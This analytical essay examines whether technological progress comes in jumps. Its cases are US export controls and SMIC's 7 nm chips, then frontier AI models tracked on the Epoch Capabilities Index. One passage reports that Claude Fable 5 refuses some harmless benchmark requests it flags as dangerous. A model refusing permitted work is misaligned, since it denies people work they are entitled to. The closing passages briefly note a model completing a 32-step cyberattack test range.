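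The government's investment has been profitable on paper. Its percentage stake fell in August 2026, when Intel sold $23 billion of new shares and the government bought none. On 30 October, Intel's share price fell 28.6% to $65.76 after the company forecast lower revenue than analysts expected. Even at that price, the full 433.3 million shares would have been worth about $28.5 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026). Intel attributed the weak forecast to a slump in PC sales caused by expensive and scarce memory chips, not to any problem with 18A.

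## China's 7 nm chip and the US export controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to Chinese factories that make chips of the 16/14 nm generation or newer. Less than eleven months later Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, began selling a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC had been shipping a 7 nm-class chip since July 2021, fifteen months before the controls, so the phone's processor was not the sudden advance that many observers took it to be.

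### Where the rule drew the line

An agency of the US Commerce Department administers the controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a company needs a licence to supply any item within US export jurisdiction for chipmaking at a factory in China if it knows that the factory makes any of the following:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or with a production node of 16/14 nm or less
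- NAND flash memory, which keeps data without power, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM with a production node of 18 nm half-pitch or less

If the supplier doesn't know what the factory makes, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technical know-how. The bureau refuses these licences by default, but decides case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries.

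The 2022 rule did not explain how to tell which node a factory was using. One commenter objected that "technology node" has no consistent technical meaning, and added that printing a layer in several passes lets equipment intended for larger features produce smaller ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the term needed a definition, and its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) ties the term to a chart of logic "node ranges" in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. A company can't change its legal position by renaming its process, although the definition still relies on the industry's names rather than on a measured density.

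The other tests depend less on names. An analyst who cuts a chip open can see whether its transistors are flat or stand up from the silicon. Intel already used upright transistors at "22 nm", so this test covers some processes that the 16/14 nm test would miss. An analyst can also count the layers of a flash chip. Half-pitch is an actual length, but another commenter asked how to determine it for DRAM, and the 2023 rule specifies a calculation.

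### Why a generation

The bureau justifies the controls by arguing that chips with smaller dimensions run faster, store more data and compute more efficiently, which helps with tasks such as simulating nuclear explosions and missiles. A slightly less dense chip would do the same work slightly less well, so none of these advantages begins at 14 nm.

The main advantage of basing export controls on a chip generation is that exporters can check it. Many earlier controls applied only if the exporter knew that a customer would use the goods for weapons. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between its civilian and defence industries, makes that hard to know. Exporters can more easily find out what kind of chips a factory produces, because equipment suppliers typically have staff there to help run the machines.

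The line was also fixed, so it would not move as the frontier advanced. This was a change of policy. According to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls* (2022), Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had previewed it in a speech three weeks earlier. Sullivan said the United States had previously used a sliding scale, trying to stay a couple of generations ahead, and now needed as large a lead as possible. Chen's *Technology roadmap of logic IC manufacturing* dates the industry's move to 3 nm to 2022. Two generations behind that would have been 7 nm, but the new line was four generations behind.

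### What a line does to a continuous process

The export controls draw a sharp line at 14 nm, where chipmaking itself has no neat division. A factory that makes only planar 28 nm chips is on the permitted side. If it takes the modest technical step of making 14 nm chips as well, suppliers need a licence for everything they send for chip production there, including production of the old 28 nm chips.

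Chipmakers also use some of the same equipment on both sides of the line. Commenters pointed out that the 2022 rule covered machines for depositing tungsten, which manufacturers had used at 90 nm and larger nodes for more than two decades. It also covered a type of cobalt deposition that was common at 65 nm. In 2023 the bureau narrowed the tungsten control and dropped the cobalt one. Lithography equipment is harder to separate by node, because the 193 nm immersion machines that print 28 nm chips in one pass can print 7 nm chips in several passes.

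Suppliers who can't tell which side of the threshold a factory is on may give up legal sales, as one commenter warned. In reply to a similar complaint, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that Chinese companies open about their capabilities would be less affected than secretive ones. That is true of a factory on the permitted side, but one that has crossed the threshold has a good reason to keep quiet. A threshold can therefore make progress beyond it harder for outsiders to follow, and a later discovery more surprising.

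### From 14 nm to a phone

SMIC began producing 14 nm chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC began making its equivalent 16 nm chips. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine from ASML, but the Dutch government never allowed ASML to deliver it. In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List of foreign organizations that exporters need a licence to supply. The department applied a presumption of denial to licences only for items uniquely required for nodes of 10 nm and below. This covered EUV machines but not immersion machines, which factories also use for older chips.

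According to Appuals' *China's SMIC is allegedly copying TSMC's technology*, SMIC had already disclosed its next process, a 7 nm node, early in 2020. Later that year, the chip designer Innosilicon announced that it had completed a design for the first version, N+1.

In July 2022 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, found SMIC's 7 nm process in a Bitcoin miner already on sale. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* calls the chip the most advanced the firm had seen from SMIC. A Bitcoin miner repeats one simple calculation and needs little memory, which makes it an easy first product for an immature process. TechInsights thought the chip might lead to a "true" 7 nm process with smaller memory cells and logic. Tom's Hardware reported in *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech* that the chips had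 been shipping since July 2021 and that initial images suggested a close copy of TSMC's process. TSMC had already sued SMIC twice for copying its technology.

The US rule came less than three months after that discovery, so outsiders already knew that SMIC had passed the 16/14 nm threshold when the bureau set it.

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023 with almost no publicity, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) agrees with the commentator Bill Bishop that the timing was an "orchestrated snub". Within days, TechInsights (2023) found that SMIC had made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000s, on its second-generation 7 nm process, N+2.

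This was a real advance over the mining chip, because a phone processor is far more complicated, needs a good deal of memory, and has to sell in the millions. James writes in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that the 9000s matched Qualcomm's phone chips on features and was a step ahead of Apple, which still used a separate modem. However, its manufacturing process was a generation older than the 5 nm process used for Huawei's earlier phone chip, the Kirin 9000, which Huawei had bought from TSMC in 2020.

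### The reactions and the rules of October 2023

The phone set off a frenzy among Chinese social media users and state media, TechCentral reported. In Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023), Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights called the chip a "slap in the face" to the United States. Silicon UK's *Huawei Phone Teardown Reveals China Chip Advances* reported that he also expected tighter restrictions. In the trade press, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro confirmed to use Chinese made chips* (2023) reported that the teardown appeared to confirm that China was more capable "than previously thought".

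Raimondo told Congress in September that the phone had upset her but that she had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. By April 2024 she was saying that the controls were working because the chip was "years behind" American ones (quoted in Manners, 2024, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*).

The US government published new rules on 17 October 2023, seven weeks after the phone went on sale. One set, on manufacturing equipment, added machines to the control list, extended the licence requirement to Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, and defined "advanced-node integrated circuits". It left the threshold for logic chips at 16/14 nm. The other set, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), revised the limits on advanced computing chips.

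Most of the work on the rules began long before the phone appeared, although they were published after it. In the equipment rule, the bureau responds to 43 public comments on the 2022 rule, and the comment period had closed months before the phone's release. The bureau had also signalled in speeches in 2022 that more controls were coming. Quartz's *A new Huawei phone has defeated US chip sanctions again* cites an August 2023 Financial Times report that Chinese internet companies were stockpiling Nvidia chips, with $5 billion on order, because they expected new restrictions on computing chips.

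The part of the 2023 rule most likely to have been a reaction to the phone is a change affecting lithography. Normally, US law covers a foreign machine only if American parts make up more than a certain share of its value. The rule reduced that share to zero for one category of immersion machine. But Reuters had already reported in June that Washington planned to block more Dutch equipment than the Dutch government would. Also in June, the Dutch announced their own licence requirement for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which took effect three days after the phone's release. The phone may have changed some details or made the rules easier to defend, but the US government was going to tighten the controls anyway.

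### Was it a jump?

TechInsights' *How SMIC joined the ranks of Intel, TSMC, and Samsung* calls the move from 14 nm to 7 nm a "big jump in technology". The size of the jump, in AI Impacts' sense of the word, depends on the actual density of SMIC's process.

Analysts disagreed about whether SMIC's process was really 7 nm. Scotten Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, compared its main dimensions with those of TSMC's 10 nm process. SMIC's gates and tightest wires had the same spacing as TSMC's, and its transistor fins were further apart. By these measurements alone, SMIC's process would belong to the 10 nm generation. But TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* found similarities with TSMC's 7 nm process. Spacing alone doesn't determine the generation, because a more compact layout can raise density without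 finer printing, as Intel's 10 nm design showed.

TechInsights estimated that SMIC took two years to go from 14 nm to 7 nm. The table shows how far ahead of Moore's law SMIC would have got in that time under three assumptions. SMIC's densities are uncertain, so the last two rows use Intel's 14 nm process (37.5 million transistors per square millimetre) in place of SMIC's.

| Assumption about SMIC's 7 nm process | Density gain | Years of progress | Jump, in years |
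|---|---|---|---|
| Two full nodes, as the names imply | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| As dense as TSMC's 7 nm | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| As dense as TSMC's 10 nm | 1.4 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

If SMIC's 14 nm process held only 30 million transistors per square millimetre, the last two figures would rise by about 0.6 years. The estimate is similar when based on SMIC's own earlier pace. SMIC had taken about four years to get from 28 nm to 14 nm, also two full nodes by name, so another two nodes in two years would again be a two-year jump. Two years is the highest of these estimates and a fifth of what AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

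SMIC's first 7 nm chips didn't advance the frontier. They came three years after TSMC's, which entered production in 2018, and were a generation behind the 5 nm chips TSMC had been making since 2020. The delay was longer for phones, since Apple and Huawei were both selling phones with TSMC's 7 nm chips in the autumn of 2018, nearly five years before the Mate 60 Pro.

Much of the surprise came from the mistaken belief that 7 nm chips require EUV. James blames the publicity around the ban on EUV machines for giving the media and politicians this idea. TSMC and Intel had both reached this generation with immersion machines alone. Anyone who knew this in 2019 could have predicted that SMIC would be able to do the same, given the machines and enough time. SMIC also knew that this route worked, which TSMC didn't when it started.

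### Yield, cost and volume

There was much more room for disagreement about how many chips SMIC could make and at what cost. Take ASML's figures of 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip with the older light and nine with EUV, and suppose each step has a 98% chance of leaving a given chip without a fatal defect, independently of the others. The share of chips that survive is then

0.98^34 = 0.50 with the older light

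0.98^9 = 0.83 with EUV

If processing a wafer cost the same with either kind of light, each working chip would cost about two-thirds more with the older kind. The 98% figure is hypothetical, and EUV steps also cause defects, but the example shows how a factory can print the right features and still have a serious yield problem.

Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, expected SMIC's 7 nm capacity to be very limited when TechInsights found the mining chip. In July 2023 Reuters reported forecasts from research firms that Huawei would return to 5G phones that year with chips from SMIC. One firm expected yields below 50% and 2 million to 4 million chips, while another thought shipments could reach 10 million. In February 2024 the Financial Times cited people close to the industry who said SMIC's yields were less than a third of TSMC's and its prices for 5 nm and 7 nm chips were 40% to 50%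 higher. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so these figures come from estimates and unnamed sources. The sources agree that production was expensive, but their estimates of its volume differ widely.

High costs might not stop China from increasing production. James thinks it could ignore the profit motive if it wanted the chips for self-sufficiency and national security.

How much a poor yield matters depends on the chip. If half of all phone processors work, and defects fall at random, a chip with six times the area has a

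0.5^6 = 0.016

chance of having no defect. Designers of large AI chips get round part of this problem by including spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, so the real penalty is smaller. Even so, a process good enough for phones may be a poor source of the large chips that AI data centres need by the hundred thousand. For a weapons programme that needs a few thousand small chips, yield hardly matters. Raimondo's remark about scale was therefore a reasonable answer to worries about Chinese AI, and a weak one to worries about missiles, although the 2022 rule was meant to address both.

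### Failed controls or a missed trend

James describes the sanctions as an attempt to keep Chinese factories at 14 nm or larger. By that standard the sanctions failed, because SMIC was making 7 nm processors for a mass-market phone within a year of the October 2022 rule.

But the rule can't have failed suddenly in August 2023, since SMIC had made its 7 nm chips before the rule existed. An export control also couldn't remove the immersion machines that SMIC already owned. If any measure failed to prevent 7 nm, it was the Entity List decision of 2020, which was aimed at nodes of 10 nm and below but set a presumption of denying export licenses only for equipment usable solely for those nodes.

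Raimondo's opposite claim isn't well supported either. SMIC's chip was years behind the frontier in 2023, but SMIC was already years behind in 2019, before most of the controls. Showing that the controls worked would require evidence that SMIC would have been closer to the frontier without them.

The better explanation for the surprise is that people hadn't followed a visible trend. SMIC had disclosed its plans in 2020, one of its customers had announced a finished design, and TechInsights had published its analysis of a 7 nm chip more than a year before the phone came out. Abt had explained in 2022 that 7 nm was possible without EUV and that SMIC had been working on it for many years. The July 2023 forecasts described the phone in advance.

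This explanation is limited because the mining chip showed that SMIC could make a 7 nm chip, but not how many it could make. Someone who had read everything TechInsights published in 2022 could reasonably have expected SMIC's 7 nm process to remain niche for several years. The phone provided new information, mainly about production volume and chip complexity. SMIC also had reasons not to publicize its progress, so specialists who take chips apart could see the trend more easily than people waiting for an announcement.

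### SMIC at 5 nm, and the present controls

James predicted in 2023 that repeated patterning could take SMIC to 5 nm and potentially to 3 nm, with lower yield and higher cost. In December 2025 TechInsights reported that the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 series, used a new SMIC process called N+3. TechInsights described N+3 as a 5 nm-class extension of the 7 nm process, but well short of the density of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

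| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | late 2019 | about 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | mid-2021 | about 3 years |
| 5 nm class | 2020 | late 2025 | about 5 years |

The gap narrowed before the October 2022 rule and widened after it, as one would expect if the controls worked. The EUV ban probably explains more of the widening than the later rules do, because TSMC came to rely on EUV at 5 nm and SMIC had been without it since well before 2022. However, three data points are too few to separate the two effects.

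SMIC's growing lag behind TSMC is also less serious in density than in years, because progress at the frontier has slowed. When SMIC shipped its first 7 nm chips, TSMC's newest process was at most 1.5 to 1.9 times as dense as TSMC's own 7 nm process. TSMC's N2, which entered production at about the time SMIC's N+3 appeared, is roughly 1.55 times as dense as TSMC's 5 nm process. N+3 is less dense than that 5 nm process, so SMIC's gap is larger than 1.55 times, but being five years late in 2025 may have left it little further behind in density than being three years late did in 2021.

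The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the export controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that supplies AI chips with data. It also expanded US jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment and redefined advanced DRAM using limits on cell area and density instead of half-pitch. On the same day, the government added 140 entities to the Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The bureau was responding partly to evidence that China was building extra factories and paying domestic companies to develop the equipment it could no longer buy.

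In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks for companies that make advanced chips for others. In September 2025 the bureau extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then in November suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

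China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The machine was producing EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was targeting working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

ASML took thirteen years to get from its first EUV prototype to EUV-made chips on the market. At the same pace, the Chinese machine would produce chips for the market in 2038. The Shenzhen team knows that the technology works and how ASML built it, but it lacks ASML's suppliers of mirrors and light sources. The machine will probably not affect the density of Chinese chips until it is fast enough for a factory, so its output in wafers per hour would be a better early warning of denser chips than the chip in the next Chinese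 phone.

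## Frontier AI models from 2023 to 2026

AI companies also make progress in discrete steps, but leading models come out weeks or months apart, while chipmakers need two years or more between nodes.

AI has no physical quantity like transistor density, so researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks, nearly 40 at launch, into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

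### The record since GPT-4

The table lists the models that set a record on the ECI, using Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026. The last row adds Epoch's later score for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI makes the GPT and "o" models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini.

| Released | Model | ECI | Step | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | | |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 | 352 |
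| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 | 40 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 | 34 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 | 38 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 135.8 | 5.8 | 84 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.4 | 55 |
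| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.1 | 56 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 4.5 | 86 |

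Frontier scores hardly rose for more than a year after GPT-4. In April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was only 1.4 points ahead of it, or 1.8 in an earlier edition of the data, where GPT-4 scores 125.8. The series looks flat partly because it starts with GPT-4. The June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113.0, so GPT-4 was about 13 points better than the company's previous generation, twice the size of any later step in the table. The Decoder calls GPT-4 an outlier at launch. Epoch's data begin in 2023 and include no earlier frontier model, so the largest step of the period may have been GPT-4 itself.

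The two largest steps in the table came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on the same day in September 2024, and together they raised the record by 6.6 points. The full o1 added 6.0 points in December. Epoch AI's earlier edition gives 5.9 points for o1-preview and 6.2 for o1, so the tenths are not reliable.

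Later steps were mostly smaller. From o1 to GPT-6 Astra, the record rose 24 points in 20.5 months, about 14 points a year.

### Steps converted to months

Converting these steps into jumps requires choosing a normal rate of progress. Since April 2024 the record has risen by roughly 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. Epoch AI also fits separate lines to reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, and to non-reasoning models, which gained 6. The next table uses AI Impacts' formula, which subtracts the months elapsed from the months of progress delivered, at rates of 15 and 6 points a year.

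| Release | Step | Months elapsed | Jump at 15 points a year | Jump at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 11.6 | −11.3 months | −10.9 months |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 months | 10.5 months |
| o1 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 months | 8.9 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 months | 4.2 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 months | 4.7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.5 | 2.8 | 0.8 months | 6.2 months |

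Measured against the faster rate, no release was as much as three months ahead of the trend. The faster rate is the fair comparison for GPT-6 Astra, since progress had continued at that rate for two years. The slower rate is fairer for the first reasoning models, because AI Impacts compares a jump with earlier progress, and the faster period had barely begun when they were released.

Even the slower rate may overstate the old trend. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3.8 points in 15 months, or about 3 points a year. At that pace, the 12.7-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 would have taken more than four years, but it took six months. That puts o1 about 3.7 years ahead of the trend, compared with four months if the trend is 15 points a year. The estimate varies so much because the pace of progress changed at about the same time as the jump. Grace found the same pattern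 in most of the historical trends whose pace changed sharply. None of these figures is close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

In Epoch's data, the first reasoning release could have been normal scatter around the older models' trend, but the second almost certainly wasn't. In mid-September 2024, the older models' trend line was at 132.6, and the band that should contain 90% of new record-setters reached up to 137.7. At 136.6, o1-mini was still inside it. When o1 came out in December, it was 3.5 points above the top of the band, which had risen to 139.2. A forecaster at the time would have been less sure, because Epoch fitted the old line using models up to February 2025.

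When OpenAI released o1-preview, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for older models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By this account, there was both a jump and a lasting change of pace. Epoch AI has also described the same period as a 90% acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It cites a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on a different measure, the evaluation group METR's estimate of how long a task AI models can complete. With so few records on either side of the break, it's hard to say which description is better.

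The frontier may recently have moved ahead of the trend again. Globaia, which republishes Epoch's data, now gives the best model a score of 174. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models is at about 168 for mid-November 2026, so the best model would be about five months ahead, near the top of the 90% band. But the scale may have changed since Epoch's September data, which gave GPT-4 a score of 126, because Globaia now gives it 122.

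### Who smooths the frontier

According to The Decoder, the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led the longest, at nearly a year, followed by o1 at a little over three months.

The company often stayed the same in those 17 changes of model, unlike in the earlier example of rivals releasing in turn. OpenAI replaced its own model in nine of the 18 changes from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Between September 2024 and June 2026, Google held the record for 16 days with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23 days with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI held it for the rest of those 21 months. The frontier was smooth in this period largely because OpenAI released new models often.

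OpenAI's rivals were close behind, however. Without OpenAI's models, the record in Epoch's table at the start of June 2026 falls from 161.7 to 157.7, a difference of about three months of progress. The largest step after September 2024 would have been 6.1 points, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Gemini 3 Pro. This calculation assumes the other companies would have done the same work without OpenAI to compete with or learn from, which is doubtful.

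Customers who stayed with one company saw much larger steps than the frontier did. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised Google's best score by 8.4 points but moved the frontier by only 2.0. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gains were 7.2 and 2.8. At 15 points a year, Google's two gains equal nearly seven and nearly six months of progress.

The Chinese company DeepSeek improved even faster. Its V3 model scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model released 25 days later, scored 139.7. R1 didn't advance the frontier, because o1 had already scored 142.7. As with SMIC's 7 nm chip, anyone who noticed only the second product would have seen a sudden advance by a company that was still behind. But DeepSeek was much less far behind than SMIC. R1 outscored the best model of four months earlier, while SMIC's first 7 nm chips came three years after TSMC's.

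A large increase in resources doesn't guarantee a new record. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with 18 times as much computation as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and scored 137.6, well above GPT-4 but 5 points below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

### A longer series

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) presents an index that goes back to 2009 and covers 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, such as translating a particular set of sentences from English to German. The index rises when someone improves on the best result for a combination, and results that more researchers have worked on get more weight. It also rises when researchers introduce a new benchmark, so it can keep growing after old tests saturate.

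Over the long run, the index grows exponentially at a roughly constant rate. It and the study's other benchmark measures double about every two and a half to three years, which is slower than Moore's law. These measures include the strength of chess programs, which Douglas and Verstyuk track from well before modern AI. Papers and patents double about every ten years.

Their explanation is that research output depends on both computing power and researchers:

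output = A × computing^0.2 × researchers^0.8

Here A stands for overall productivity. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from the share of income that American research organizations spend on pay, rather than fitting them to the data. If computing doubles every two years and nothing else changes, output grows 15% (a factor of 2^0.2) every two years and doubles in ten. That matches the growth in papers and patents, but the benchmarks grew several times faster. This may be partly because AI research took a growing share of all computing power, while the model holds that share constant.

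The index is smooth partly because many small improvements add up more evenly than a few big ones. None of the ten increases that Douglas and Verstyuk mark on their chart involved better results on more than 43 combinations. But the index can't show whether recent AI progress is smooth. It counts Atari games and medical images alongside language models, and the study appeared in January 2025, before most of the models in the table above. The researchers also compare the index with their formula using only 14 yearly observations, too few to show a jump of a few months.

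### What an index can hide

A large change in one ability may barely move an average. Suppose an index is the plain average of 40 tests, and a new model raises its score on one of them from 0% to 62% without improving on the rest. The average rises by only 1.55 points. The ECI weights its tests in a more complicated way, but it has the same weakness because it is meant to measure what the tests have in common.

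ECI scores also depend on which benchmarks the index includes. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI added nine benchmarks to its collection in June, some of them on cybersecurity, and another 13 in early July, seven of which feed into the ECI. Adding benchmarks broadens the index but can also change the scores of models released years ago.

These revisions can change which model holds the record. In the edition of the data where GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, so Fable 5 never led. In the September edition, Fable 5 is ahead by 0.8, and ProPakistani reported a lead of one point. Epoch's 90% range for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, eight times as wide as the 0.8-point gap. The difference between the two models is probably more certain than the ranges suggest, because they were scored on many of the same tests, but the exact date on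 which a record was broken is often little better than a guess. Trends over several years are much less affected.

A company's safety rules can also affect its model's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5 refuses requests that it flags as dangerous, including some harmless ones in tests. An evaluator can count the refusal as a failure or let an older Claude model answer instead. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. At that rate, up to eight points on a 100-task test could depend on the evaluator's choice. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. A model can gain points from such a change without becoming more capable.

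Comparing scores from two versions of an index is even riskier. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points in September, level with Claude Fable 5.1. By November the company had revised its index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the new scores as 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It puts GPT-6 Astra at about 57 on the revised index, so GPT-6.2 Astra improved by about five points, not the nine suggested by subtracting the September score from the November one.

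Neither index shows how much a given level of ability costs. In the November comparison, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched the old Astra at $1.01 per task, compared with $6.24 for the old Astra. The price of that level of performance had fallen by more than 80% in eleven weeks. A plot of the best scores would not show this drop, just as a plot of transistor density does not show improvements in yield.

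### A benchmark that moved all at once

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI model in unfamiliar interactive environments that it must explore to solve. People can solve all of them, but when the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

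All three scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% and more efficient use of actions than OpenAI's human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation also measured the 99.9%, on the same day, but with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. The 37-point difference therefore reflects the harness, and only the score from the standard harness can be fairly compared with the score from March.

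Claude Opus 5 raised the benchmark score from almost zero to 30% without setting a record on the ECI, a general index. It scored 161.6 on the ECI, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro and 6.6 points above Claude Opus 4.6. At 15 points a year, a 6.6-point gain would take just over five months, which is close to the five and a half months between Anthropic's releases of the two Claude models.

The way Epoch builds its index helps to explain how both can be true. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, says that it uses item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on a common scale of ability and difficulty. In a simple version, a model's expected score on one benchmark is

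1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s measures how sharply scores rise with ability. The table takes s to be 0.5 and assumes that ability grows by 15 points a year.

| Time | Ability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −10 | 0.7% |
| 4 months | −5 | 8% |
| 8 months | 0 | 50% |
| 12 months | 5 | 92% |
| 16 months | 10 | 99.3% |

Ability rises at a constant rate, but most of the visible improvement comes in the middle eight months. This is a milder form of the threshold effect. With the same value of s, raising the benchmark score from 0.50% to 62.7% takes an 11.6-point gain in ability, and GPT-6 Astra is 12 points above Claude Opus 4.6 on the ECI. The close match is partly luck, since the value of s is only illustrative, and the July score fits less well. Still, the jump in the benchmark score didn't require an equally large jump in general ability.

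The March result was poor evidence of what AI models couldn't do, because the score was so close to zero that it gave almost no information about how far away success was. Someone tracking a broader measure would have had a better chance of predicting the rise, but would also have needed to know roughly how difficult the new benchmark was on that measure's scale.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted set of users access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its general ability seems to have been close to trend. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies' claims, drew that conclusion from its ECI score.

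The evidence for this reading is weaker than it looks, because Mythos Preview doesn't appear among the record-setters in Epoch's public data. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, because the two sets of tests overlap little. Anthropic checks for acceleration by fitting a two-piece line to the scores over time. When only a few models come after the bend, the second slope depends heavily on those models and on where the bend is placed.

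Judging by a rough comparison with a later model, Marcus was probably right about general ability. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5, released in June, as a "Mythos-class" model that it had made safe for general use. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on Epoch's index. If Mythos Preview was already that good in early April, when the trend stood at about 159.5, it was three points above the trend, or two and a half months ahead, and still inside the 90% band. Fable 5's refusals may have lowered its score a little, but Anthropic also had two more months to improve the model.

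In cybersecurity, by contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found Mythos Preview above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step test range, a practice network in which an attacker must succeed at every stage. Finishing the range is weaker evidence of a jump than the results on separate tasks, because slightly better reliability at each step can be enough to finish, as in the earlier example of a 32-step task.

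The risk to a defender, however, depends on whether the model completes the whole attack. A model that stops after 25 of the 32 steps may do little damage, while one that completes all 32 can take over the network. An ordinary improvement in the model can therefore suddenly increase the risk, and an index of general ability won't show when this will happen.

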